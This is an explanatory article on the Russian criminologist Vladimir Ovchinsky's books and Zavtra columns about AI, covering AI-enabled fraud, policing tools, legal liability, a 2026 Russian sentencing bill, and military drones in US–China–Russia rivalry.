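# Vladimir Ovchinsky's writing on AI, crime, law and security

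## Who is Vladimir Ovchinsky, and where does he write about AI?

Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky (born 1955) is a Russian criminologist and retired police major general who headed Russia's Interpol bureau in the late 1990s. He holds a Doctor of Sciences in law, the higher of Russia's two research degrees, and the state title of Honoured Lawyer. He writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) relates to crime, policing, law, war and rivalry between the great powers, and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field.

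Ovchinsky writes about AI mainly in books, many co-written with Elena Larina, and in columns for Zavtra, a Russian nationalist newspaper and website. Many of the columns translate or summarise a foreign article, with varying amounts of commentary. A sentence published under his name may therefore be his own, written jointly with Larina, or taken from an American reporter.

### Police, Interpol and the Constitutional Court

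Ovchinsky graduated with honours from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk, in Siberia, in 1976. He spent the next ten years in the police of Moscow Oblast, the region around the capital, and then worked at the ministry's All-Russian Research Institute from 1986 to 1992. In 1995 he became an assistant to the interior minister, and from 1997 to 1999 he ran the Russian bureau of Interpol.

Each Interpol member country has a national central bureau, staffed by its own police, which exchanges requests and information with the other bureaus. Interpol's own staff do not make arrests. The Soviet Union joined in September 1990, and the Moscow bureau is part of the Interior Ministry. Falaleev (2026), in *Полицейская дипломатия* ("Police Diplomacy"), recalls that the bureau's legal footing in post-Soviet Russia came with the presidential decree of 30 July 1996 on the country's participation in Interpol.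 Ovchinsky arrived about a year after the decree, when the bureau dealt with ordinary cross-border crime. In Falaleev's interview, the lawyer Yuri Zhdanov says Interpol is supposed to do only police work and stay out of politics, but concedes that wars and disputes between states get in the way.

He then left government, working as a journalist at the newspaper Moskovskiye Novosti from 1999 to 2001 and as a vice-president of SUAL, an aluminium company, from 2001 to 2002. From 2004 to 2011 he was back in public service as adviser to the chairman of the Constitutional Court, which decides whether Russian laws agree with the constitution. He has also advised the interior minister and the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of Russia and several other former Soviet republics. He is a member of the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy, a Moscow body in which officials,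 scholars and businesspeople discuss strategy.

None of these jobs was technical. The closest thing to a technical influence in his biography is Pobisk Kuznetsov, a Soviet systems scientist who worked on methods for planning large projects and whole economies. Ovchinsky has called himself Kuznetsov's student, but it is hard to judge from that remark alone how much he took from him, so his police career is the safer guide to what he looks for in a new technology.

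His press comments from just after his years at the Constitutional Court fit that reading. His profile page on the Russian opinion site Osobaya Bukva, *Владимир Овчинский*, lists him as a criminologist and vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. The five latest items on the page date from December 2011 to March 2012, and none is about technology. They cover the French police siege in Toulouse in which the gunman Mohammed Merah died, a proposal in the Russian parliament to lower the age of criminal responsibility to 12, attacks on police officers, official claims of success against militants in the North Caucasus, and an Interior Ministry forecast that crime would get worse. Five headlines from one winter are a small sample, but this was ordinary work for a retired general whom journalists call for comment on crime.

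### The partnership with Elena Larina

Ten years later, Larina and Ovchinsky published *Digital Revolution* (2022), subtitled *Benefits and Risks: Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Everything*, with Book World, a Russian publisher. It surveys AI alongside other technologies, including cryptocurrency and blockchain, quantum computing, the 5G phone standard, and several kinds of network. These networks are the Internet of Things, which connects everyday devices; the Internet of the Body, which connects devices that people wear or have implanted; and the Internet of Everything, which also includes people and data.

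According to the book's sales description, cars, aircraft, medical devices, payments and power grids all now depend on large numbers of computer programs, which increasingly depend on one another. This makes the whole system harder to understand and, in most cases, harder to control. The description also says that Larina and Ovchinsky start from the thesis that any advanced technology has three groups of users. The state and society use it for economic and social development. Armies, police forces and special services use it to fight better and to keep public order. Criminals and terrorists use it to do harm.

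The description divides up the world as a policeman would, counting the first two uses as good and placing the danger in the third. Under this scheme, a police force that buys a surveillance system is doing good by definition, and there is no obvious place for a government that turns the system on its own citizens or an army whose automated weapon picks the wrong target. Sales copy simplifies, and the book may not follow the scheme in every chapter, but the description does show where the authors begin, with the offender who gets hold of the technology and the state that has to keep up. Its other questions are how people can protect themselves from cyberattacks, which countries deserve to be called cyberpowers, and where Russia stands in that race. The last two belong more to strategy than to criminology, and Ovchinsky moves between the two fields throughout his work on AI.

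Larina's name comes first on the book, but the order is alphabetical in both Russian and English, so it doesn't show who wrote what. The thesis of the three users is therefore a joint claim, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Ovchinsky alone.

### The columns in Zavtra

The newspaper columns carry only his name, which makes them look like the simpler case. They are the harder one.

Zavtra's website publishes some of Ovchinsky's pieces as an "author's blog" and others in a section called "Translations". Three columns from the autumn of 2026 appear under "Translations". *ИИ стал умнее людей?* (2026) ("Has AI Become Smarter than People?"), of 9 September, relays a Washington Post report on OpenAI's announcement that it had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее*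 (2026) ("How Xi Jinping Plans to Conquer the Future"), of 26 September, follows a New York Times report from Beijing and Shenzhen. *ИИ и сознание* (2026) ("AI and Consciousness"), of 4 October, presents the ideas of the technology writer Jeff Stibel, taken from Popular Mechanics.

The "author's blog" label does not distinguish columns from these, though it should. Ovchinsky's *Революция ИИ* (2026) ("The AI Revolution"), of 31 July, carries the label, but it opens by naming four New York Times journalists and their article of two days earlier, then gives their account of the boom in data centres. The visible changes are a new headline, with a question beneath it about what consequences to expect, and the move of the American headline, about a looming and inevitable flood of AI, into the first sentence. *ИИ с думой о будущем* (2026) ("AI with a Thought for the Future"), of 28 October, has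 the same label and rests on an essay by Linda Kinstler published in the same newspaper two days before. Ovchinsky names his source, with a date, near the start of all five columns, so he is not hiding the borrowing. But a reader who relies on the label alone, or sees a single paragraph quoted elsewhere, can easily mistake an American journalist's judgement for Ovchinsky's own.

The Russian column appeared two or three days after the foreign article in four of the five cases, and six days after it in the other. These pieces quickly bring Zavtra's readers foreign news about AI. Ovchinsky, who has a police and security background, chooses what to translate, even where the sentences aren't his own.

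Zavtra's contributors do not share a single view of AI. In Bagdasaryan and Goncharov's *Опасная метафора* ("A Dangerous Metaphor"), an interview of 3 December 2026, Vardan Bagdasaryan denies that artificial intelligence exists. He calls the phrase a metaphor that leads people to treat a machine as human, and says that people are declining morally, socially and intellectually while attention goes to technology. By contrast, Ovchinsky had passed on a Washington Post report in September in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company has reached AGI. Zelentsov's *Автомат Калашникова завтрашнего дня* ("The Kalashnikov of Tomorrow") is closer to Ovchinsky's work in subject and method. It discusses AI in war and builds on American material, beginning with a book by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

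### The Izborsky Club

Zavtra's founder, the novelist Alexander Prokhanov, also set up the Izborsky Club, a conservative and nationalist discussion group that began work in 2012. Ovchinsky is a member. Korneychuk (2018), in *Принципы и противоречия Изборской доктрины* ("Principles and Contradictions of the Izborsk Doctrine"), links the club's creation to the mass opposition protests that had just taken place in Russia and describes it as an intellectual centre with close ties to the state. Sukhankin (2021), in *The "Izborsk Club"*, describes it as a platform that brings together outspoken opponents of the West, ultra-conservative intellectuals and members of the nationalist elite, with the support of at least part of the country's leadership.

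The club's members do not share one doctrine. Dolgina (2025), in *В поисках консенсуса* ("In Search of Consensus"), quotes the club's description of itself as a synthesis of Russian believers in a strong state, "from socialists and Soviet patriots to monarchists and Orthodox conservatives". One current within it is neo-Eurasianism, the view that Russia is a civilisation of its own, distinct from Europe. Kuzmin (2026) examines that current in *Современное неоевразийство как часть идеологии Изборского клуба* ("Contemporary Neo-Eurasianism as Part of the Izborsky Club's Ideology") and ranks the club among the largest Russian nationalist organisations today. The membership has extended well beyond professional ideologues, so Ovchinsky, a retired police general with a doctorate in law, is not out of place. SourceWatch's *Izborsk Club* reproduces a description that lists the economist Sergei Glazyev,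 then a presidential adviser, the Nobel laureate Zhores Alferov and the novelist Zakhar Prilepin as members.

According to the same description, the club's main task is to write analytical reports for the Russian authorities and for society. Whether the authorities act on them is disputed. The Interpreter's *Is the Izborsky Club Losing Its Clout?* (2014) credits the club with a major influence on Vladimir Putin's thinking, including on the annexation of Crimea. But the article was prompted by a complaint from Prokhanov and fellow member Alexander Dugin that they had lost status and access.

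*The Izborsky Club, or the New Conservative Avant-Garde in Russia* (Laruelle, 2016) gives an account of Russian think tanks that would explain both halves of that story. It describes a growing field of think tanks that occupy different ideological niches and put out "products", which the authorities can try out, make official or reject. If that is right, the club has real access to officials but no control over their decisions, so membership is weak evidence that anyone in government has adopted Ovchinsky's ideas about AI. His years as an adviser at the ministry and the court are better evidence that officials have wanted his opinion, though the Constitutional Court post, at least, was a lawyer's job.

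## What does he say AI changes in crime, policing and law?

Four of Ovchinsky's books deal with crime and new technology. He wrote two of them alone. Judging by the titles, *Technologies of the Future Against Crime* is about how new tools can help the police, and *Criminology of the Digital World* is about digital criminology, the study of how digital technology changes crime, offenders, victims and crime prevention. He wrote the other two with Larina, and they focus on AI. *Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime* (2018) seems to cover AI and crime, and *Artificial Intelligence. Ethics and Law* (2019) seems to cover the rules for AI.

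Titles don't show what a book concludes, so the thesis of the three users, from the sales description of *Digital Revolution*, is a firmer guide to what he argues. It supports an outline of his case, in which offenders get hold of the same AI as everyone else and the police must use it too or fall behind. But the thesis is later than all four books, and Larina shares it. The thesis is not enough evidence to credit him with a particular forecast about deepfakes or a particular rule on who is responsible when a machine does harm. On those points the evidence comes from Russian lawyers and officials who work on the same questions, and none of the examples below is his.

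### What an offender gains

AI makes old offences easier to commit and some new ones possible. A round table in the Russian journal Security Index, *Высокотехнологичная преступность* ("High-Tech Crime"), made the same distinction for the internet as a whole, between old offences (fraud, blackmail and theft) and new kinds that the security agencies often can't handle.

Fraud is the clearest example of AI saving criminals work. Fraudsters used to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and spending days studying a single victim. Software that writes fluent text can tailor a message to each of those thousands with almost no effort. *Criminological and criminal-legal aspects of remote fraud involving deepfake technologies*, a Russian study, identifies the main danger as personalised attacks and automated social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up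 money or secrets. In Plusworld's *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal*, Maxim Buzinov of the security company Solar says large language models have made it easier for novices to carry out attacks. The same article cites the Bank of Russia for a 2.5-fold rise in a year in fraud involving deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made with AI to imitate a real person. Without the number of cases at the start, the increase could mean many cases or only a few.

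AI's effect on physical crime is harder to judge. Elena Antonova (2022), in *Технологии искусственного интеллекта – субъект преступления или орудие / средство совершения преступления?* ("AI Technologies: Subject of a Crime or Instrument?"), says a drone or robot helps an offender because it can go where a person can't safely go, keeps the offender away from explosives or poison, and is hard to detect. Antonova, a law professor at a prosecutors' university in Vladivostok, also repeats a forecast that criminal groups will commit murders disguised as technical accidents. The drone attacks in the article did happen, but a drone with a human pilot doesn't need AI, and the disguised murders are only a forecast.

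The crime statistics don't count offences involving AI separately. According to Antonova, the Interior Ministry recorded 294,400 offences involving information and telecommunications technology in 2019 and 510,400 in 2020. Their share of all recorded crime rose from 8.8% in 2018 to 25% in 2020, and growth then slowed to 8.1% in the first ten months of 2021. These figures reflect crime moving to phones and the internet, much of it during the pandemic, and most of it would have happened without AI.

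The figures don't show that gangs are early adopters, either. Efremova (2025), in *Криминологическая характеристика компьютерной преступности и новые методы ее предупреждения* ("Computer Crime and New Methods of Preventing It"), reports that computer crime grew by a third from 2020 to 2023 and that the damage passed 210 billion roubles. But the typical offender under chapter 28 of the Criminal Code, which covers hacking and malicious software, acted alone and in a town. Organised crime may still be an early adopter, because chapter 28 leaves out ordinary fraud and the police probably catch loners more easily than groups working from abroad.

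### One fraud from start to finish

Antonova describes a British energy company that lost nearly £200,000 to telephone fraud. The attacker used a program to imitate the chief executive's voice and authorise payments to an account at a Hungarian bank. The program learns a person's voice from recordings and then produces new sentences in that voice.

Under Russian law this would be a property offence, and the use of AI would change little. The fraudster deceived an employee and took the money. The program is an instrument, like a forged signature, and the person who ran it is the offender. Antonova would consider a heavier penalty only where AI makes an offence substantially more dangerous. It arguably does here, because faking a familiar voice defeats the check most people rely on.

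Finding the caller is the difficult part. When the company is in one country and the account is in another, the police of at least two states have to exchange requests, as Ovchinsky's Interpol bureau used to do. A company can protect itself more easily, without AI or a new law, by calling the executive back on a known number before it pays.

### What the police could do with it

As the title *Technologies of the Future Against Crime* suggests, Ovchinsky generally sees technology as a means of fighting crime. The tools include predictive policing and facial recognition.

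Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to forecast where crime will happen or who may be involved. In the simplest version, a program uses the places and times of past offences to estimate where the next ones are likely, and commanders send patrols there. Other programs score people on how likely they are to be involved in a crime. Facial recognition turns the image of a face into a set of numbers, compares it with the numbers for people on a list, and alerts an officer when two sets are close enough.

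Antonova notes that Russian law enforcement already routinely uses AI to search camera footage for offenders, identify people and read number plates. *The Intelligent Image and Meaning Recognition Systems in the Crime Prevention System* suggests that authorised security agencies could also use AI to detect signs of planned crimes online, because people sometimes announce a crime there before they commit it and nobody notices. Medvedeva (2026), in *«Мог бы применяться»* ("It Could Be Used"), reports on discussions among officials and lawyers about which tasks investigators and courts might hand over to AI, on the condition that a human takes the final decision.

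The main objection to predictive policing is that police records show where officers found crime, which depends partly on where they looked. If a program sends more patrols to a district because of its bad record, the patrols will find more offences there, the record will get worse, and the program will appear to have been right. If past policing fell more heavily on one ethnic group or on the poor, the forecasts will repeat that imbalance. Scoring individuals also puts people under suspicion for what others with similar data have done, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

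Facial recognition can make many mistakes even with a small error rate. Suppose cameras scan a million faces in a day, ten of them belonging to wanted people, and the system wrongly flags one innocent face in a thousand. The police get about 1,000 false alerts and at most ten true ones. Officers will mostly stop the wrong people if they treat an alert as an identification, but will do little damage if they take it only as a reason to look again.

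Antonova also raises privacy, giving the example of transport cameras that scan passengers' faces. Their developers promote them as a way to pay fares without a ticket, but the police could also use them to find out who travelled where.

Human control, the usual safeguard, is weaker than it sounds. Lapshin (2022), in *Технология искусственного интеллекта как потенциальная угроза для охраняемой уголовным законом общественной безопасности* ("AI Technology as a Potential Threat to Public Security"), points to American states where judges use software to help set sentences. Although the judges made the final decisions, they could not explain why some sentences were fair, and defendants have appealed against those sentences.

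The thesis of the three users counts police use of technology as good by definition and does not answer these objections. As a former adviser at the Constitutional Court, Ovchinsky almost certainly knows the argument from rights, and his answer to it would most likely be in the book *Ethics and Law*. But the thesis gives no reason to think he would limit the police.

### Who answers for the harm?

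Antonova bases responsibility on how the harm came about. A developer or manufacturer should answer for a careless mistake, an intruder for breaking into the system and altering it, and a developer for building the system to do harm. Antonova concedes that in all three situations investigators will struggle to identify whose act was the main cause and to prove that it caused the damage.

This agrees with the Russian code of AI ethics that an industry alliance and several other organisations signed in October 2021. Under the code, a person or company is always responsible for what an AI system does. Developers should provide for human supervision, keep records of important decisions and, where reasonable, let people cancel the system's decisions. The code appeared two years after Larina and Ovchinsky's book on ethics, so the book cannot have endorsed it.

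Lapshin lists six parties who could be responsible for an accident involving a self-driving vehicle: the driver on board, a remote driver, the owner, the manufacturer, the software developer, and anyone who tampered with the software or the road's communications. Four managers from Skolkovo, Russia's technology park, disagreed when Lapshin asked them about responsibility. One blamed the author of the software and another the manufacturer. A third, whose company makes medical products, said that once the state has registered a product as safe, only the user should answer for misusing it, a rule that would benefit manufacturers. The fourth would hold manufacturer and operator equally responsible and let an investigation of each accident establish fault, which seems the most workable answer.

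Uvarkin (2026), in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of AI Systems"), argues that the law will not recognise AI systems as legal subjects. Antonova allows that a future system acting on its own decisions might be guilty of a crime, provided that legislators first give it legal capacity and work out what a guilty mind would mean in a machine. Lapshin thinks that punishing a machine would be a mere formality, since it would neither make up for the harm nor deter the next offence. Lapshin argues instead that states should treat AI that can act independently of human will as a weapon of mass destruction, and make it a crime to develop or use it.

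Lapshin is less worried about existing systems, but the reasoning is less convincing. Lapshin argues that current law can cope for now, largely because no smart machine can yet act outside human control, as the programmer has written every possible solution into it in advance. That was already a poor description of systems that learn from data in 2022, and it fits today's AI agents even less. If the description is wrong, the argument that current law can cope is much weaker.

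Ovchinsky's own position can only be inferred. In the thesis of the three users, technology is something people use, which fits best with Antonova's view that a human is always responsible. But according to the same sales description, interdependent programs are becoming harder to understand and control. When nobody understands the whole system, it is hard to show that any one person was careless, so a court may have no one it can convict even under a rule that a human is always responsible.

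### What Russian scholars make of the books

Antonova and Lapshin discuss many of the same topics as the two joint books, but neither discusses the books themselves. Antonova's sixteen references include a 1975 Soviet work on criminological forecasting but nothing by Ovchinsky or Larina. Lapshin reviews several Russian theories of liability without mentioning either author. These are only two articles, and other scholars may well use the books.

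Rashitkhanov (2026), in *Трансформация преступности под влиянием искусственного интеллекта* ("The Transformation of Crime under the Influence of AI"), writes that criminology has not yet made full sense of AI, and that some studies cover its use in preventing crime but too few examine how it affects crime itself. Larina and Ovchinsky had published a book with both AI and crime in its title eight years earlier. That book evidently did not settle the matter for academic criminologists, though it is unclear whether Rashitkhanov finds it inadequate or simply wants more research.

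### The Russian bill of 2026

In July 2026 the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes, announced a bill to make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance. BFM.ru's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026) ("VPNs and Neural Networks Will Become an Aggravating Circumstance") gives the wording as committing a crime with information and communication technologies, "including artificial intelligence technologies". The bill also covers VPNs and proxy servers, which hide an internet user's location.

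Karpenko (2026) reports in *Бастрыкин предложил ужесточить наказание за преступления с использованием ИИ* ("Bastrykin Proposes Tougher Punishment for Crimes Using AI") that the committee's chairman, Alexander Bastrykin, argued that Russian law has no general rule of this kind, although offenders can now use such technologies even to commit murder or drive someone to suicide. In Govorit Moskva's *Заслуженный юрист РФ счёл «оправданным»* (2026) ("Honoured Lawyer Finds It 'Justified'"), the retired federal judge Sergei Pashin supported the change. He explained that the Criminal Code's list of aggravating circumstances is exhaustive, so a court can't add AI to it without an amendment.

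The bill's wording is very broad. Almost every fraud now involves a phone or a message, so the rule would aggravate nearly every case and would not distinguish the more serious ones. Bastrykin says in Zvezda's *В СК решили считать ИИ и VPN отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (2026) ("Investigators Decide to Treat AI and VPNs as Aggravating") that the bill concerns cases where the technology was the main means of the crime, but the wording that BFM.ru quotes contains no such limit. Ilyukhin (2026) reports in *Закон об отягчении приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN могут принять* ("Law on Heavier Sentences for Crimes with AI and VPNs May Pass") that Anton Tkachev, a member of parliament, expected the bill could pass in the autumn. Tkachev also said that lawful use would stay lawful and that the bill targeted technology that helps offenders cover their tracks or get around security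 systems.

Other proposals followed. In September an Interior Ministry official suggested treating AI as an aggravating factor in offences such as libel, illegal access to computer data and the creation of malicious programs, according to Nakanune.RU's *МВД хочет строже наказывать за преступления с использованием ИИ* (2026) ("Interior Ministry Wants Stricter Punishment for Crimes Using AI"). This is easier to defend because it ties the heavier penalty to particular offences. In late November Ekaterina Torkunova, a professor at the Foreign Ministry's university, proposed adding a separate offence for crimes using AI to the Criminal Code, according to RAPSI's *Торкунова предложила ввести отдельный состав за преступления с применением ИИ* (2026) ("Torkunova Proposes a Separate Offence for Crimes Using AI").

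Lapshin had rejected both a special offence and an additional aggravating element four years earlier, arguing that as long as AI is only a tool, the existing articles on computer crime, public safety, transport and harm to persons already cover the people who use it. This seems right for the cloned voice, which fraud law already covers.

The bill closely matches the thesis of the three users. It raises the penalty for criminals who use AI and puts no new limit on its use by police. But Bastrykin justified the bill by a gap in the code, so the match is no evidence that anyone drafted it with Ovchinsky's books in mind. The Moscow lawyer Andrei Knyazev supports the other half of Ovchinsky's outline, that the police must keep up. In Kazakov's *Эксперт заявил, что признание ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством снизит преступность* (2026) ("Expert Says Treating AI as Aggravating Will Reduce Crime"), Knyazev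 says that heavier sentences would probably help, but that specialised police units with younger recruits would help more, since many of the offenders are abroad.

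## How does he see AI in war and in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia?

In Ovchinsky's writing on war, the state has to keep up with other states, above all the United States, much as it has to keep up with offenders in his writing on crime. He and Larina wrote two books on war, *Cyberwars of the 21st Century* (2014) and *World War: All Against All* (2015). His recent Zavtra columns on the subject mostly pass on what American officials, companies and journalists say.

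### The two war books

The Russian subtitle of *Cyberwars* is *What Edward Snowden Kept Quiet About*. Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents in 2013 on how the agency and its partners collect data from telephone and internet networks. Larina and Ovchinsky therefore seem to begin with networks that foreign intelligence services have already entered. Spying and sabotage both require access to someone else's computers, so a service that can read a power company's systems can sometimes also switch them off.

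The second book is subtitled *The Anglo-Saxons' Latest Concepts of Warfare*, using the usual Russian political label for the Americans and the British together. Its Russian title, *Мировойна*, is an invented word that joins the word for war to *мир*, which means both "world" and "peace". It can mean a world war or a war that goes on in peacetime, and "all against all" suggests that armies are not the only ones fighting it. The title page alone is weak evidence for this reading, and any such claim would be both authors', not Ovchinsky's alone. But the reading fits their later thesis of the three users, which covers criminals and terrorists as well as armies.

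Defining war so broadly that it includes spying and propaganda makes it hard to say what peace would look like or which response would be proportionate. International law lets a state use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but not against either of these.

Both books are older than today's chatbots and AI-guided drones, so they are a poor guide to what Ovchinsky thinks of either.

### From computer networks to minds

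Cognitive warfare means attempts to weaken an opponent by changing how people perceive, think and decide. It is closely related to cyberwar, because the same network can be used to attack a power station and to send messages to the people who depend on it. AI makes it easier to tailor those messages to each reader, as it does for fraudsters.

In *Геополитическое эхо когнитивной войны* ("The Geopolitical Echo of Cognitive War"), Kefeli traces the current debate to publications in 2020 and 2021 by NATO specialists, including François du Cluzel of the alliance's innovation hub in Norfolk, Virginia. According to Kefeli, they proposed a sixth domain of military operations, after land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, aimed solely at people's thoughts, feelings, worldview and ideology. NATO officially recognises only the first five.

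Larina and Ovchinsky's war books came out five or six years before those publications, so the pair can't have taken the idea of cognitive war from there, though they may well have had a similar idea under the older name, information war. Kefeli treats cognitive war as something NATO specialists want to wage on their opponents, while NATO writers usually describe it as something Russia and China already do, so each side can call its own activity defence.

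The concept is also hard to test. Analysts can count how many people saw a message, but it's much harder to show that it changed anyone's mind, let alone a government's decision. Journalism and advertising also try to change minds, so a government that accepts the concept can treat unwelcome news as an enemy operation.

### What he takes from the Pentagon

Zelentsov's short history of American doctrine provides background to Ovchinsky's columns. In 2014 the United States adopted the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead by investing in AI, autonomous systems and robotics. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a $2 billion AI campaign, and that year's National Defense Strategy named China and Russia as the main rivals. By Zelentsov's figures, the military budget for AI rose from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

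Ovchinsky's column of 20 June 2026, *Трамп и Пентагон готовятся к будущим войнам* ("Trump and the Pentagon Prepare for Future Wars"), discusses an order that President Trump signed on 11 June under the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that lets the president make companies put defence contracts first. In the passages Ovchinsky relays, Trump finds that limited factory capacity, unreliable supply chains and long delivery times could undermine the supply of munitions and missiles. He tells the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to arrange "voluntary agreements" and plans of action with industry.

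The column's italicized summary goes further. It describes Trump as forcing private companies to raise production and the order as a sign of serious worry about munitions stocks after the war with Iran. The law does let him compel companies, but the instruction to Hegseth concerns voluntary agreements. The summary's wording may come from CNN, which Ovchinsky cites for much of this account. The worry about stocks has better support. Ovchinsky cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the war used up about half of the American Patriot and THAAD interceptor missiles. Mark Cancian, who co-wrote the think tank's report, expects replacing the munitions to take one to four years. Hegseth denied that there was a crisis and said the media had invented it.

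The order has nothing to do with AI, but Ovchinsky puts it next to a speech that does. On 16 June Joseph Jewell, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology, told a conference in Arlington, Virginia, that hundreds or thousands of drones run by AI could achieve a superior effect. He said that many people in Ukraine were still flying drones by hand, and that control by AI, or with its support, would be the natural next step. Together, the two stories suggest that the United States has run down its expensive missiles and is looking to large numbers of cheap, smart drones. That argument is reasonable, though Jewell also said that expensive weapons are still needed.

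Jewell's second lesson from Ukraine was that American industry should learn to develop new weapons faster. Ukrainians were fighting with weapons invented, built and brought into service since the war began. One measure to speed up development was a "patent holiday" that let companies use about 500 of the Pentagon's patents for free.

Ovchinsky attributes the analysis in his October 2026 column *Будущее беспилотных систем* ("The Future of Unmanned Systems") to "the Pentagon site National Defense". *National Defense* is the magazine of the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents American defence companies, and the article draws on a conversation with Paul Fermo, president of the drone maker Robinson Unmanned. Zavtra's readers could easily mistake a manufacturer's view of the market for American military doctrine.

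The article picks out five trends:

- Designs for unmanned systems now change within months, sometimes weeks, while traditional weapons programmes take years.
- Aircraft, ground robots, vessels, sensors and human operators will have to work as one group, over secure links that survive jamming and carry very little data.
- As the machines themselves get cheaper, the military advantage shifts to their software.
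- More of the analysis happens on or near the machine, which then gives people recommendations in real time.
- Civilian uses such as inspecting infrastructure enlarge the market and bring costs down.

The list is sensible, and the war in Ukraine supports at least the first item. But the article also argues that export rules should leave American firms free to sell abroad, in a world market it puts at $100 billion a year, which is a position one would expect from a drone maker. The fourth trend also does not settle who decides to fire, since a person can accept or refuse a recommendation.

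### How the drone forecast has held up

The forecast in the June column is Jewell's, though Ovchinsky deserves credit for choosing it. Four months later, its general direction looked right. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("The Development Can No Longer Be Stopped"), a Ukrainian interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, reports growing use of drones with AI in the war and discusses why electronic jamming may become less effective against them.

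A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, so a jammer that cuts the link near the target makes the drone miss. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and onboard software follows its image and steers the last stretch without the link. Defenders have to stop the drone another way, such as by shooting it down or setting out dummy targets to fool the software.

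The Pentagon is also reorganising. On 1 October, SecurityLab's *Пентагон создаёт отдельное командование для автономной войны* (2026) ("Pentagon Creates a Separate Command for Autonomous War") reported that drones, robots and AI would get their own command under a four-star general. *Пентагон планирует создать командование по применению автономных систем* (2026) ("Pentagon Plans a Command for the Use of Autonomous Systems"), in the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, gave the planned date as 2027. In November, Kolinichenko's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны* (2026) ("Pentagon Intends to Put AI into Armour and Sea Drones") summarised a US government audit office report on ten AI projects in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The military's priority was automatic target recognition. The army, for instance, wants sensors on its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle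 that find and track enemy drones so that the crew can respond quickly. Special forces are building a system called CHAOS that would let air and sea drones operate together autonomously.

Most of this fits the weaker half of Jewell's forecast, control with AI support. Software that steers one drone to a target a pilot has chosen does far less than software that runs a thousand drones, and of these projects only CHAOS is clearly aimed at the stronger half. The forecast was also hard to get wrong, because "with the support of AI" covers almost any drone with a modern camera.

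### A ban, human control or a build-up?

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. A drone that follows a target marked by its pilot does not meet this definition unless its software is also allowed to pick a new target when the link fails. An inspector could not tell the two kinds of drone apart from the outside, which is one reason a ban would be hard to enforce.

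Zelentsov sets out the arguments for and against giving AI more control in war. In 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, because they would be cheap and fairly easy to make, and that an arms race would follow if any major power developed them. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher accept that defence will become automated but want people to keep the essential controls, because such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, have no agreed rules of deterrence. James Johnson, a military analyst, doubts that AI can do a commander's job but expects it to take on command duties anyway. People tend to trust AI too readily in a crisis with a huge amount of data, including when they are unsure what to do. Johnson thinks AI will probably become a strategic actor in effect, possibly by accident but more likely because people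 choose to let it. In favour of autonomy, Schmidt has argued that the United States must invest in it to stay ahead, and he expects drones to replace soldiers and crewed artillery altogether.

Diplomats are arguing over the same points. In August the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that weapons were close to choosing human targets by themselves, as Saifullin (2026) reports in *Кому жить — решат машины* ("Machines Will Decide Who Lives"). The Washington Post then reported that Russia and the United States had in effect blocked work on a binding treaty at talks in Geneva, according to Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) ("Talks on Regulating AI in the Military Sphere"). Those talks run by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

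In *Международная обстановка делает человечество беззащитным перед ИИ* ("The International Situation Leaves Humanity Defenceless Before AI"), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Boiko (2026) writes that delegates reportedly deleted the requirements that AI systems work predictably and reliably, that ethical norms be taken into account, and that a person check targets chosen by an algorithm before an attack. Boiko notes that other outlets trace the account to Nicole van Rooijen, who has a side in the dispute as head of the coalition Stop Killer Robots. Boiko also writes that Russia, China, Japan and the United States are all working on systems to manage military AI agents that do reconnaissance, pick targets and can use weapons.

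Ovchinsky's own position is unclear. In the two drone columns he relays the views of people who want to build more drones faster, but translating a drone maker's views doesn't mean he shares them. The thesis of the three users is slightly better evidence. It counts an army's use of technology to fight better as a good use, which is hard to reconcile with a ban but consistent with a Russian build-up. It is compatible with human control but doesn't require it. Lapshin is much closer to a ban than anything in that thesis, since he would make it a crime to develop AI that can act independently of human will.

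### China through an American reporter

Ovchinsky introduces his column on Xi Jinping by telling readers that Vivian Wang of the New York Times shows how the Chinese leader's wish is becoming reality. That is his own wording, and Wang writes less confidently about it in her report.

Wang traces the policy to June 2014, when Xi told China's leading scientists about a paper that predicted China would be the largest market for intelligent robots. Xi wanted China to be the leading producer as well, and asked whether its technology was good enough. Pan Yunhe, a senior AI researcher, then set up a group to work out a long-term strategy. Pan argued that China's huge population would supply data to train AI and customers for it. The national plan of 2017, which repeats Pan's paper almost word for word in places, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

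The Chinese state pays for much of this. Economists estimate that government funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. American private investors put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone, so until recently China's state funding was small by comparison. The Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, which could narrow the gap if the money arrives.

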